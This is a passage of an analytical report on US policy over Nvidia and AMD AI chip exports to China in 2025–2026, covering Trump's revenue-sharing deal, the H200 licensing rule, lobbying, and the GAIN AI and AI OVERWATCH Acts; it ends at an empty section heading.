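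Trump's deal answered part of the economic nationalists' complaint by giving the United States a visible share of what Nvidia earned in China. Sánchez, Doggett and Thompson (2025), three House Democrats who opposed the arrangement, quote him as saying he wanted Nvidia to "pay us as a country". They also cite a report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had suggested extending the idea to other industries. Huang similarly told Fox Business that exports would bring in tax revenue and create American jobs.

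The arrangement satisfied people who mainly wanted the government to get a better deal, and loyalists who wanted Trump to make the decision. It did not satisfy Oren Cass or Moolenaar, because a chip can do the same things in China whether or not Nvidia has paid 25% on it. American Action Forum's *Trump's Political Tax on Nvidia Chips to China* argues that the payment casts doubt on the security case for the original ban. Taking 15% of the revenue didn't make the H20 any safer, so either the chip was still dangerous or there had been little reason to ban it in April.

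A defender could reply that security risks are a matter of degree, so revenue might reasonably settle a close decision. But $600 million is less than the federal government spends in an hour, and it is hard to believe that so little money would change a careful judgment about China's military capabilities. The revenue was much more useful for presenting the decision to voters and Republican politicians.

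### Export taxes and license fees

The Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state. The government may charge exporters a fee for a service, but the Supreme Court has been strict about what counts as one. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration pay-to-play tactics on AI chip sales to China?*, in 1998 the court struck down a charge on cargo leaving American ports, even though Congress had called it a user fee. A payment of 15% of revenue looks even more like a tax, since it rises with the value of the sale and isn't tied to any service.

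The Export Control Reform Act is a separate obstacle because it prohibits the government from charging a fee in connection with an export license application. Lawfare argues that the revenue shares were such fees, because Trump's statements suggest that the companies would not have received licenses without paying.

In Reason's *Trump administration plans to tax more American companies on overseas sales* (2025), Clark Packard of the Cato Institute suggested a possible defense of the charge, which is that the constitutional ban limits Congress, whereas the president imposed this charge. Packard added that this raised a more basic problem with the separation of powers. The defense looks weak because a president generally needs Congress's permission to impose a tax, and Congress can't permit a tax that it has no power to impose.

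It was unclear who would take the government to court. Nvidia and AMD were the obvious candidates, but they wanted the licenses. A Cato Institute commentary called the deal probably unconstitutional but said it might not be challenged soon. Lawfare lists others who might have grounds to sue, including competing chipmakers, American AI companies whose Chinese rivals would get the chips, and customers whose orders might take longer.

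For the H200, the administration found a different way to collect the money. Nvidia could ordinarily ship the chip straight from Taiwan to China. The January rule offers case-by-case review only for chips exported from the United States, and Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that BIS still presumes denial for shipments from abroad. On January 14, the day after BIS released the rule, Trump imposed a 25% duty on importing chips of this class. A licensed H200 therefore takes a detour:

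1. Nvidia brings the chip from Taiwan to the United States.
2. The government collects 25% of its value as an import duty.
3. An American laboratory tests a sample from the shipment.
4. Nvidia exports the chip to China under its license.

The 25% share is formally an import duty, not an export tax or a license fee. JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* suggests that the administration may have chosen an import duty to avoid the statutory ban on fees. The BIS rule doesn't mention any payment, although Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* describes the 25% share as one of the rule's conditions.

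The import duty is easier to defend than the 15% deal, but critics have questioned its legality too. It falls on chips that are ultimately going to China, so a court might see it as an export tax collected a few days before the chips leave the country. Routing the chips through the United States also made them less attractive to Beijing. According to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, Chinese officials worried that hidden vulnerabilities might be added there.

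### Nvidia's access to the administration

The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* links the H200 decision to the strong personal relationship Huang had built with Trump. In May 2026, Trump invited Huang to join his trip to Beijing and picked him up in Alaska on the way.

Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026) reports that in January Tim Teter, Nvidia's top lawyer, told more than a dozen officials writing the export terms that he had met with Trump and Huang, and that "He wants this to go fast." Freedom Bunker is a weaker source than the news agencies. Even if the quotation is accurate, it is Teter's account of what Trump wanted, and Teter had an interest in speeding up the officials' work.

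The Washington Examiner asked whether the 15% revenue-sharing deal was a "pay-to-play" arrangement. Nvidia owed that money to the government, so the deal differed from a political donation. Neither The Straits Times nor Freedom Bunker connects the licenses to any donation by Nvidia or Huang.

Teter described another kind of influence when four members of Congress questioned him in private on December 2, 2026. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's summary, the Commerce Department showed Nvidia its proposed conditions for the H200 sales in early 2026. Nvidia then asked Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu for their views, and they suggested edits. Kessler, the head of BIS, asked Teter to join a call with several agencies and summarize the Chinese companies' comments.

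It is unclear whether the department accepted any of the edits. Boursorama's *L'avocat de Nvidia affirme que les géants chinois de la technologie* reports that a spokesperson replied that licensing agencies have long discussed proposed conditions with applicants, and that the final terms protected national security. Talking to Nvidia was ordinary, and officials need to know how data centers operate to write workable rules for them. But the conditions were supposed to restrain the Chinese buyers, who had an obvious reason to suggest weaker ones.

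Trump never approved sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China, and BIS approved only about a quarter of the chips that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell there.

### Would sales keep China dependent?

David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, argued that the United States would keep some leverage over Chinese AI systems if they ran on American chips, while a ban on sales would encourage China to develop its own chips. Louis-Vincent Gave, who runs the financial firm Gavekal, compared this strategy to that of a drug dealer trying to get a customer hooked.

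Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in January 2026 that China could not be made "addicted". He argued that China would build its own chip industry anyway, and that American chips would help its AI companies during the years this took. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) presents his view alongside that of Huang, who, like Amodei, has money at stake.

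Sacks's strategy works only if Chinese companies buy H200s instead of Chinese chips. If they buy both, the sales increase China's computing power without reducing Huawei's income. In the short run, most companies would probably have bought both. Chips were so scarce in China that the government was rationing factory capacity to give Huawei priority, according to a report cited by the House Select Committee on China (2025). Huawei could expect to sell nearly everything it made, whether or not Alibaba also bought from Nvidia.

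The argument is stronger over a longer period, because Chinese factories will eventually make more chips, and companies that already use CUDA, the software platform for programming Nvidia's chips, would be slower to switch to Huawei. The United States might also gain some leverage from being able to stop future sales. But Washington had banned the H20 in April and allowed it again in July, which gave China good reason to avoid depending on American chips.

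Feith (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, answered Sacks's argument by noting that China became a leader in solar panels, batteries, drones and high-speed rail without facing comparable American export controls. These cases are good evidence that access to foreign products does not reliably stop China from making its own. They don't show whether a ban speeds up Chinese development, since none of those industries faced one.

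Feith also objected to measuring success by Nvidia's share of the Chinese market. Chinese companies could use Nvidia's chips to train better models and build stronger cloud services, then compete with American companies elsewhere. A strategy that helped Nvidia keep its customers in China might therefore cause Microsoft or Anthropic to lose customers in Brazil.

Huang's statements don't always fit the argument. In May 2026 he said that China had "all the chips they need", according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*. If that were true, selling H200s would create little dependence. But Chinese companies were acting as if they needed more chips. Alibaba alone had sought about 950,000.

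### How far behind is Huawei?

White House officials who favored the H200 sales pointed to Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 of the company's Ascend chips. They found that it performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, which uses 72 Blackwell chips. Moolenaar's committee accepted that the Huawei system was faster but noted that it used more than five times as many chips, which matters a great deal when China's main constraint is the number of chips it has.

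The performance gap between individual American and Chinese chips depends on which ones are compared. An investment director quoted by Reuters in December 2025 estimated that the H200 had two to three times the performance of the best Chinese chip. Feith said that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips, so its smaller lead is consistent with Feith's numbers.

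Estimates of Huawei's output differ widely but can be reconciled. The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* cites the research firm IDC's finding that Huawei shipped about 812,000 AI chips in China in 2025. In July of that year, Moolenaar had estimated that Huawei's main manufacturer would produce only 200,000, but his figure covered a single model and assumed that production had not grown since 2024. Huawei also had chips from abroad, because TSMC had made nearly 3 million for a company that turned out to be a front for Huawei. Its shipments could therefore exceed what Chinese factories were making.

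DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts that Chinese companies will ship 2.12 million high-end chips for cloud computing in 2026, an increase of 136%. This implies they shipped about 900,000 in 2025, far below IDC's count of 1.65 million, probably because DIGITIMES leaves out weaker chips. DIGITIMES expects Huawei to account for more than half of the 2026 total, or over a million chips. The estimate Feith gave the Senate put Huawei's 2026 production at the equivalent of only 62,000 to 160,000 B300s. Both forecasts can be right if one B300 is equivalent to roughly 7 to 17 Huawei chips.

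Huawei looks like a serious rival by number of chips but very far behind by computing power. Sacks's side tends to cite chip counts, while the hawks cite computing power. Computing power is the better measure for training large models, but the number of customers learning to use Huawei's chips may matter more for Nvidia's commercial concerns.

### Nvidia's share of the Chinese market

The figures for Nvidia's share of the market range from 95% to nothing.

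| Nvidia's share | Period | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | Before US controls tightened | China's market for advanced chips |
| 55% | All of 2025 | AI accelerator cards shipped in China, by number |
| "Zero percent" | 2026 | Huang's description of Nvidia's current position |

The 95% figure comes from Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). The 55% figure comes from IDC and represents 2.2 million cards; Chinese companies had 41% and AMD had 4%. BGR's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Claims The Company Now Has 'Zero Percent' Market* reports Huang's figure.

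These numbers cover different periods and products. IDC's covers all of 2025, including the months when Nvidia could sell the H20, and counts every card equally, however powerful it is. Huang was describing a time when Nvidia had lost its H20 business and had yet to deliver H200s in any quantity. He also had a reason to choose the most alarming figure, since he was trying to persuade Washington that its restrictions had failed. None of the three figures includes chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia.

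The fall from 95% is the best evidence for Sacks's argument, because Chinese chipmakers clearly gained customers after the controls began. But the Chinese government also contributed to the fall by telling companies, from the summer of 2025, not to buy the chips that Washington allowed them to have.

### Buyers and the state in China

Alibaba and ByteDance contacted Nvidia about the H200 within days of Trump's announcement. Chinese chips were good enough for much of their inference, but no Chinese chip could match the H200 for training. Zhang Yuchun, a manager at the Chinese cloud company SuperCloud, predicted in Business Day's *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia’s H200 chips* (2025) that leading companies would buy a lot of H200s, "although in a low-key manner".

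They had good reason to be discreet, because in August 2025 Beijing had told companies to stop buying the H20, citing security concerns. Chinese regulators also questioned Nvidia about whether anyone could track the chips or turn them off remotely. The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban* reports that the order left about 700,000 chips idle. In September regulators told large technology companies to stop buying another chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and announced that Nvidia had violated antitrust terms from 2020.

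Chinese officials held emergency meetings about the H200 in December. One proposal would have made companies buy a certain number of Chinese chips with each H200. In January 2026 the government reportedly approved purchases of 400,000 H200s but told companies to buy only when necessary, and one source said the conditions were too restrictive to produce orders. In July, officials told companies they could get limited quantities for training. The total might be under 200,000. Officials wanted companies to use Chinese chips first for inference.

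With this policy, China tried to use American chips where it had no substitute while protecting Huawei's market everywhere else. Moolenaar had feared something close to this, and Sacks had wanted the opposite. By January 13, when BIS released its rule, Sacks was saying that China was "rejecting" the H200 and outfoxing American strategy, according to a headline noted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026).

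Alibaba's chip business shipped 265,000 AI cards in 2025 and Baidu's shipped 116,000. Protection against Nvidia helped these businesses but hurt another part of each company. Huawei had a much simpler interest in keeping Nvidia out.

Analysts disagree about what Beijing wanted. McGuire thought its refusal was almost certainly a negotiating tactic, because Chinese companies badly needed the computing power. Feith considered several possibilities, including that some officials wanted to force companies to use Huawei's chips and that others were holding out for Blackwells. He also noted that companies might already be getting better chips through smuggling or rentals. The restrictions continued for nearly a year after Trump's offer, which suggests they were more than a short-term tactic.

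The delay raised costs for Chinese companies. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that by the end of October 2026 a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the unofficial market, roughly three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million units of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card that American rules allowed.

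### Approved, stored and stopped

In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released the licensing records. According to the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026), Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million H200s and MI325Xs to companies with Chinese ties. BIS had approved 879,868 of them across 21 applications by May 11. That is close to Khawam's estimate of the H200 cap, but it includes AMD's chips, which have a separate cap.

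Tencent and its subsidiaries got approval for all 150,000 chips they requested, Baidu for all 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for all 4,000. Alibaba got approval for 75,000, about 8% of its request. The Pentagon lists all four as Chinese military companies, and together they account for 31% of the approved chips. But only Tencent was on the list when BIS approved the sales. The Pentagon added the other three in February 2026, quickly withdrew them, and listed them again in June.

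Few H200s had reached China by July 2026, although licenses allowed their sale. A Commerce Department official told Congress on February 24 that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). None had been delivered by mid-May. In July, a senior official described the number shipped to mainland China and Hong Kong as "very few" (Quaggin, 2026). Nvidia told investors in August that the Chinese government was restricting sales.

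Deliveries then increased. Neither Nvidia nor the government has published a price per chip, but assuming $25,000, Nvidia's $2.4 billion of sales in the following quarter would represent 96,000 chips, about 11% of the number approved. CNA's sources said several large internet companies had each received about 10,000, which fits a total in the tens of thousands.

CNA also reported, citing two unnamed people, that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to let them in. At $25,000 each they would be worth $15 billion, so Nvidia can't have counted most of them in its $2.4 billion of sales. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded those chips as sold to China, or the estimate is too high. If the estimate is roughly right, Beijing was holding back far more licensed chips than it had let in.

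On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips to China* reports that she gave no reason. Huang had resigned five days earlier, and Congress was investigating the company.

The January rule stayed in force. Bessent said on November 20 that older chips needed no further restrictions. Huang returned as chief executive later that month, at Trump's urging. On December 1, he again argued to lawmakers against a complete ban. Nvidia could therefore resume shipments without a new rule, as long as its licenses remained valid and Beijing agreed to take the chips.

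## The GAIN AI Act and the dispute between chipmakers and cloud companies

Shortly before Trump approved H200 sales to China in December 2025, Congress came close to passing a law that would have made such sales much harder. The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them to China. The Senate passed it in October as part of the annual defense bill, but negotiators removed it from the bill in December.

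### What a chipmaker would have had to certify

Senator Jim Banks introduced the act as a separate bill on November 6. US Congress' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) would require a chipmaker to get a license before selling an advanced data-center chip to a company based in a "country of concern" or owned by a parent company there. About two dozen countries qualified, including China and Russia. To apply, the chipmaker would have to certify that it had given American buyers a right of first refusal, had no backlog of American orders, and wasn't offering foreign buyers better prices or terms. BIS would have to deny any application without the certification.

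Suppose that Nvidia wants to sell 10,000 H20s to Alibaba.

1. Nvidia publishes a notice that the chips are available. It doesn't have to name Alibaba or reveal the price.
2. American buyers get at least 15 business days to ask for them. A startup in Indiana requests 2,000, and then has 15 more business days to take "material steps" to complete the purchase.
3. Nobody else in the United States wants the remaining 8,000. Nvidia must still check for overdue American orders, both for H20s and for comparable chips that use a similar production process or supply.
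4. Nvidia finds that it is late in delivering Blackwell chips to Microsoft. If Blackwells count as comparable, Nvidia can't certify, and BIS must refuse the license for all 8,000.
5. If Microsoft's order is on time, Nvidia has to look 12 months ahead, taking into account what it has told investors. If it can't reasonably foresee a backlog or a loss of production capacity for American buyers, it certifies, and BIS reviews the application.

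The backlog test was much stricter than the right of first refusal. Few American companies would want an H20 when they could buy something better, so first refusal alone would probably have stopped few H20 sales. Under the backlog test, one late delivery to Microsoft could block a sale to Alibaba even if Microsoft did not want the chips Alibaba was buying.

The test was also vague. An order counted toward a backlog only if the chipmaker couldn't fill it within "commercially standard" times. In late 2024, Nvidia's Blackwell chips were sold out for about a year, so a year's wait might have been standard. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) warned that regulators could use this language to second-guess honest companies. But the bill also required BIS to write the guidance on what created a backlog, so an administration that wanted to approve sales could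 have defined the term narrowly.

Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, wrote in The Washington Post that the act would also have given Congress 30 days' notice of sales and a right to block them. The November text contains neither provision.

### Better terms for cloud companies

The sponsors changed the bill considerably during the autumn. The US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), which John Moolenaar drafted in early September, required a license to export advanced chips to any country outside a few favored groups. This would have inconvenienced companies like Microsoft and Amazon, which build data centers around the world.

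The November bill required new licenses only for countries of concern. It also exempted "trusted United States persons" from existing license requirements when they sent chips to their own data centers in other countries. To qualify, a company had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States, have no more than 10% Chinese or similar ownership, and pass annual checks.

These terms resembled those the AI Diffusion Rule had offered large American cloud companies, but without the rule's caps on how much computing power they could put in any one country. Microsoft had opposed those caps. The GAIN AI Act would also have given it easier exports and priority over Chinese buyers.

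Bloomberg Government's *Senator Bucking Nvidia Opposition Tightens AI Chip Export Bill* (2025) reported on October 23 that the sponsors had revised the bill, and quoted Banks as saying the changes made it "stronger in a lot of ways." News of Amazon's support came three weeks later. The changes may have helped persuade Amazon, but the timing alone doesn't show that the company asked for them.

### An alliance with several aims

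*Senator Banks Introduces GAIN AI Act* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2025) lists the bill's original cosponsors as Republicans Tom Cotton and Dave McCormick and Democrats Elizabeth Warren, Chuck Schumer and Chris Coons. Banks later said he disagreed with Warren on "99.9 percent of issues" but agreed with her on this one.

The bill appealed to economic nationalists because it put American customers first. Security hawks wanted fewer chips to reach China, and the bill let the Republicans among them pursue that without openly opposing Trump, who had just allowed H20 sales there. In *Congress blinks on AI and China national security fears*, Axios quoted Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy, as saying that Congress could regain some control over exports "without going against the president's H20 policy." Banks's spokesperson said that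 the senator trusted Trump's judgment on China.

Democrats did not need to be so tactful. Warren accused Nvidia of favoring Chinese manufacturers over American companies that needed its chips, and she could present the bill as a remedy.

Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* reported in October 2025 that no major AI developer had published a formal position on the bill. MacKenzie, who was campaigning for the bill, said this was because Nvidia could punish a critic by moving it "to the back of the line." He offered no example, but a company that depends on one supplier for scarce chips has an obvious reason to keep quiet.

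The companies' positions became clearer in mid-November, mainly through a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources. Ammon News' *Amazon, Microsoft Back Effort to Curb Nvidia's Exports to China* and Business Recorder summarize the report.

| Company | Position | How it became known |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | For | Public support, according to the Journal |
| Amazon | For | Its cloud officials told Senate staff privately |
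| Anthropic | For | The Journal's report; its chief executive already supported export controls publicly |
| Meta and Google | None taken | The Journal's report |
| Nvidia | Against | Public statements |

Even this much corporate support was unusual. Miller noted that hardly any companies had publicly backed earlier export controls, even those that stood to gain from them. He attributed the change to several years of chip shortages and to the prospect of Alibaba and Huawei using American chips to compete with American cloud companies abroad.

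### Was there a shortage?

Nvidia said the bill was trying "to solve a problem that does not exist" and that the company never deprived American customers to serve others. Nvidia's opponents pointed to Huang's own statement on an August 2025 call with investors: "Everything's sold out. H100s sold out. H200s are sold out." Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) quoted the remark in a letter to Senate leaders that Oren Cass of American Compass also signed.

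Nvidia later said that Huang's comments were about renting chips from cloud companies. On this account, cloud companies had rented out all the chips they owned, but Nvidia could still supply new ones. The technology analyst Paul Triolo made the same distinction and suggested that waiting months for an advanced chip might be normal. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, had said in July that there were "more than enough chips" for the next couple of years.

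Gregory Allen of the think tank CSIS disagreed, arguing that since 2022 demand for Nvidia's chips had always exceeded what TSMC could make, so any chip sold to China left one fewer for other buyers.

The cloud companies' own statements are some of the best evidence against a simple chip shortage. Brookings quotes Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, who said in late October that the company had been short of "the space or the power" rather than chips. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the next day that the bottleneck might be power, though it could become chips at some point. A company without enough electricity to run more chips gains little from getting them sooner. Microsoft and Amazon may therefore have cared less about priority access to chips than about weakening Chinese competitors and exporting their own chips more freely.

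The letter also argued that the act would not hurt Nvidia if the company was right about supply, because with no backlog it could certify and then sell to China. This argument is strong, but it overlooks that the process would delay a sale by weeks and that a Chinese buyer would know an American company could take its chips at the last minute. Brookings predicted that this uncertainty would push prices down. Chinese companies had so few alternatives that they would probably have tolerated some uncertainty.

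A bigger danger for Nvidia was that it might be unable to certify at all. The bill counted statements to investors as evidence of a future backlog, so Nvidia could hardly tell shareholders that demand exceeded supply and then tell BIS that no customers were waiting.

### Older chips

The bill covered many chips that Nvidia could sell under earlier rules. It applied to any data-center chip with a memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second, including the H20.

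Thomas Howell, a trade lawyer, argued in CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* that the bill would restrict even older chips that posed no threat to national security, and that rationing them in favor of American buyers was protectionism. He also expected the paperwork to slow deliveries to everyone, and compared the bill to the AI Diffusion Rule. That comparison fits the September drafts, which had broad license requirements, better than the November text.

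The sponsors answered that making older chips can use up capacity needed for newer ones. Moolenaar's amendment stated that chips for embargoed countries were taking up production that would otherwise serve Americans. It called for restricting less advanced chips only while American companies were waiting for them. The letter to Senate leaders said that older and newer chips share fast memory, the base layers on which manufacturers mount chips, and the packaging lines that join processors to their memory. Nvidia replied that selling the H20 had "no impact" on its supply of other products.

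If Nvidia had to choose between making H20s and Blackwells, the sponsors had a good economic reason to include older chips. But that reason had little to do with security, so Howell was partly right about protectionism. His assumption that a chip was harmless because the rules had allowed it was weaker, since the Trump administration had blocked the H20 on security grounds that April and Moolenaar still considered it dangerous.

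Free-market critics disliked the whole approach. Reason's *The GAIN AI Act Looks More Like Protectionism Than National Security* (2025) called it, in effect, a government price control. It also described a clause in the September Senate version that would have required exporters to certify that foreign buyers would not use the chips to compete with American companies outside their home market. The clause's purpose was plainly commercial, and the November text omitted it.

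### The campaign against "doomers"

Before the Senate voted, Nvidia campaigned against the bill by blaming it on "AI doomers", a mocking term for people who think that AI could destroy humanity. Conservative Republicans had written the bill, but Nvidia presented it as a product of left-wing paranoia. The company had already said that the AI Diffusion Rule was based on "doomer science fiction", and it argued that the bill would have similar effects.

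This was partly true. The bill's supporters included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, whose sister organization warns that AI could cause human extinction. But the fund's policy lead, Brian McGrail, described the bill as "America First, for AI", and its text contains nothing about AI escaping human control. Banks had long been a China hawk and did not need people worried about extinction to persuade him.

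The label was probably meant to make Republicans suspicious of a bill they would otherwise like. It surprised and annoyed some Republicans who supported the bill, and the Senate passed it anyway.

### Did Nvidia spend $5 million?

Banks told Huang at a Senate hearing in December 2026 that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill, Eastland reports. Companies must disclose their federal lobbying spending every quarter. Quiver Quantitative reproduces Nvidia's filings for the first and last quarters of 2025, and Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) gives the figures for the second and third.

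| Quarter of 2025 | Nvidia's federal lobbying |
|---|---|
| January–March | $940,000 |
| April–June | $620,000 |
| July–September | $1,900,000 |
| October–December | $1,440,000 |
| **Total** | **$4,900,000** |

A later filing for the last quarter gives $1.46 million, which would raise the total slightly. Banks was right about the overall amount. He also had good grounds for saying "dozens of lobbyists". Nvidia's disclosures listed 34 in 2025, up from four in 2022, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*.

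However, the $4.9 million covers all of Nvidia's lobbying of Congress and federal agencies. The first-quarter filing, made months before the sponsors proposed the bill in September, lists general issues such as export controls and energy. The last-quarter filing lists the defense bill alongside the Chip Security Act, quantum computing and workforce development. Nvidia spent at most about $3.4 million, its total for the second half of the year, on lobbying against the GAIN AI Act, and probably much less.

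The filings also leave out help from others. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which opposed the bill, spent a record $1.8 million on lobbying in 2025. A former official told CBS News that Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, had come to dominate the association, and that the group often just repeated Nvidia's views.

The bill's supporters had more money than Nvidia, so spending doesn't explain the outcome. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* puts Amazon's total lobbying spending for the year at $17.89 million and Microsoft's at $9.36 million, together more than five times Nvidia's. Both companies also lobbied on many other subjects, but they could easily have matched Nvidia's spending on this bill.

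### From the Senate vote to defeat

Roger Wicker, the chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee, included the measure in his package of amendments to the defense bill. Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) reported on September 26 that David Sacks was urging Senate Republicans to remove it. They kept it, and the Senate passed the defense bill on October 9. The House version had no equivalent, so the measure's survival depended on the final negotiations.

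By mid-November, Trump had still not taken a public position on the GAIN AI Act. Around November 20, news broke that White House officials were urging Congress to reject it (Shanthi M, 2025, *Nvidia May Have Just Scored Big In DC*). Some officials also argued that the Commerce Department already had the authority it needed.

Huang met Trump in Washington on December 3, then met Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee. The Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia’s CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* reports that Senator Mike Rounds found the discussion healthy, while Senator John Kennedy refused to attend because he didn't consider Huang objective. Huang was trying to defeat the GAIN AI Act, but he expressed roughly the same principle as the bill when he told reporters that American companies should have "the best and the most and first".

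By then, negotiators had reportedly left the act out of their text, which was due for release that Friday. Transport Topics' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* attributed this to a person familiar with the text. Huang called the decision "wise" and said the act would have been "even more detrimental to the United States" than the AI Diffusion Rule, according to The Straits Times.

### Why the larger alliance lost

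The bill's support was weaker than it looked. Senators had approved it as part of a large package, and many might not have voted for it on its own against the president's wishes. Senator Banks had attracted Republicans partly by presenting it as compatible with Trump's policy. Once the White House campaigned against it, they could no longer support the bill without opposing Trump, and Republicans in Congress were generally deferring to him on technology deals with China.

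The private negotiations also favored the GAIN AI Act's opponents, because they needed only one chamber's leaders to reject it and never had to vote against putting American customers first.

The cloud companies also did not fight as hard as Nvidia. The bill threatened Nvidia's access to a whole market, while it offered Microsoft and Amazon a useful advantage, and they had many other interests in Washington. Amazon lobbied for it only in private. Most of the news about the two companies' support came after the Senate vote, about three weeks before the final text.

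Warren said a year later that Huang had lobbied to kill the provisions "and he won". It is unclear how much his lobbying mattered, because Sacks already favored selling more American chips to China. Nvidia's similar arguments against the AI Diffusion Rule had failed under Biden, but this time the White House agreed with them.

A weaker version of part of the bill survived as the supply conditions in the January 2026 rule on H200 sales. Those conditions did not require exporters to offer the chips publicly to American buyers first, and BIS could drop them whenever it chose. Banks was still promoting his own version in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chip Controls Must Pass Congress, China Hawk Banks Urges* (2026). By July he had a new proposal that would require the Commerce Department, rather than the chipmaker, to certify to Congress that exports would not undermine American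 supply.

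## The AI OVERWATCH Act and the split among Trump's supporters

On December 18, 2025, ten days after Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China, Representative Brian Mast of Florida introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress review such sales. Mast, a Republican, chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and all six original cosponsors were also Republicans. Supporters of the GAIN AI Act had tried to avoid a fight with Trump over China, but Mast's bill made one much harder to avoid because it would cancel licenses the Trump administration had granted.

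### Notice for some chips, refusal for others

The version that Mast's committee approved on January 21, 2026 divides data-center chips into "covered" and "restricted" chips. BIS would have to notify Congress at least 30 days before licensing a covered chip for a Chinese company, and would have to refuse every application for a restricted chip. The same rules would apply to buyers from Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, and to foreign subsidiaries of companies based in any of these countries.

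In June, Mast proposed adding the bill to the House's defense bill. The text, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), covers a chip if it meets any of these tests:

- a performance score of at least 4,800
- a score of at least 2,400 and a performance density of at least 1.6
- a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2
- a memory speed of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second, a link speed of at least 1,100, or a combined speed of at least 1,700

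A covered chip is also restricted if its score reaches 21,000, or if its density reaches 21 and its score is at least 1,600.

| | H20 | H200 | B300 (a Blackwell chip) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance score | 2,368 | About 15,800 | 54,000 |
| Meets a processing test? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meets the memory test? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Score of 21,000 or more? | No | No | Yes |
| Result | Notice to Congress | Notice to Congress | Refusal |

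The H20 is the hardest to classify. Its score is just too low for the second test, and its density, about 2.9, is just too low for the third. Khawam writes only that the memory test "may still capture it," but the H20's memory bandwidth is about 4,000 gigabytes per second, nearly three times the limit, so the test almost certainly covers it.

The bill has a separate rule to stop chipmakers from designing products to fit the limits. BIS must refuse to license any chip that a company first markets after January 1, 2026 and that meets any of the three processing tests. Nvidia could still apply to sell the H200, but not a new chip of the same power.

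This rule would stop another chip like the A800, but it leaves out the memory test. An exact copy of the H20 launched in 2027 would meet none of the processing tests, so BIS could license it after notifying Congress.

### What a sale to Tencent would require

BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent under the January rule, but the public did not see the figures until November 2026. Under the OVERWATCH Act, BIS would have had to send the application and the proposed license to two congressional committees before approving the sale. It would then have had to wait 30 days, or 60 if it sent the notice between July 10 and September 7, around Congress's summer break.

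BIS would also have had to certify, among other things, that the government had no information indicating that the buyer supports, or has ever supported, China's military, intelligence, surveillance or hacking. That would have been hard to certify about Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company.

Another certification is that the sale won't harm America's lead over China in total computing power. Taken literally, this would rule out every sale, since each chip sent to China narrows the lead a little. An official who favored a sale could argue that the effect was too small to matter, and the bill doesn't appoint anyone to overrule that judgment. Whether the certifications ban sales or are only a formality could therefore depend on the administration.

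Between December and June, the bill became stricter about security but less strict about American supply. Mast's original version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), did not permanently ban any class of chip, but it required officials to certify that there were enough major components, such as fast memory, to meet all American demand. The June text requires only that a sale not reduce what is available to American buyers. The security hawks gained more from these changes than the economic nationalists did.

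Both versions would cancel existing licenses for covered chips. BIS would then have to refuse all new applications until two weeks after the administration gave Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. The strategy would have to address whether China would cut back its own chip development if it could buy American chips. David Sacks's case for selling the H200 depends on China doing so.

The bill also exempts chips that "trusted" American cloud companies send to their own data centers outside China and other embargoed countries, much as the GAIN AI Act does.

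### How long the thresholds would last

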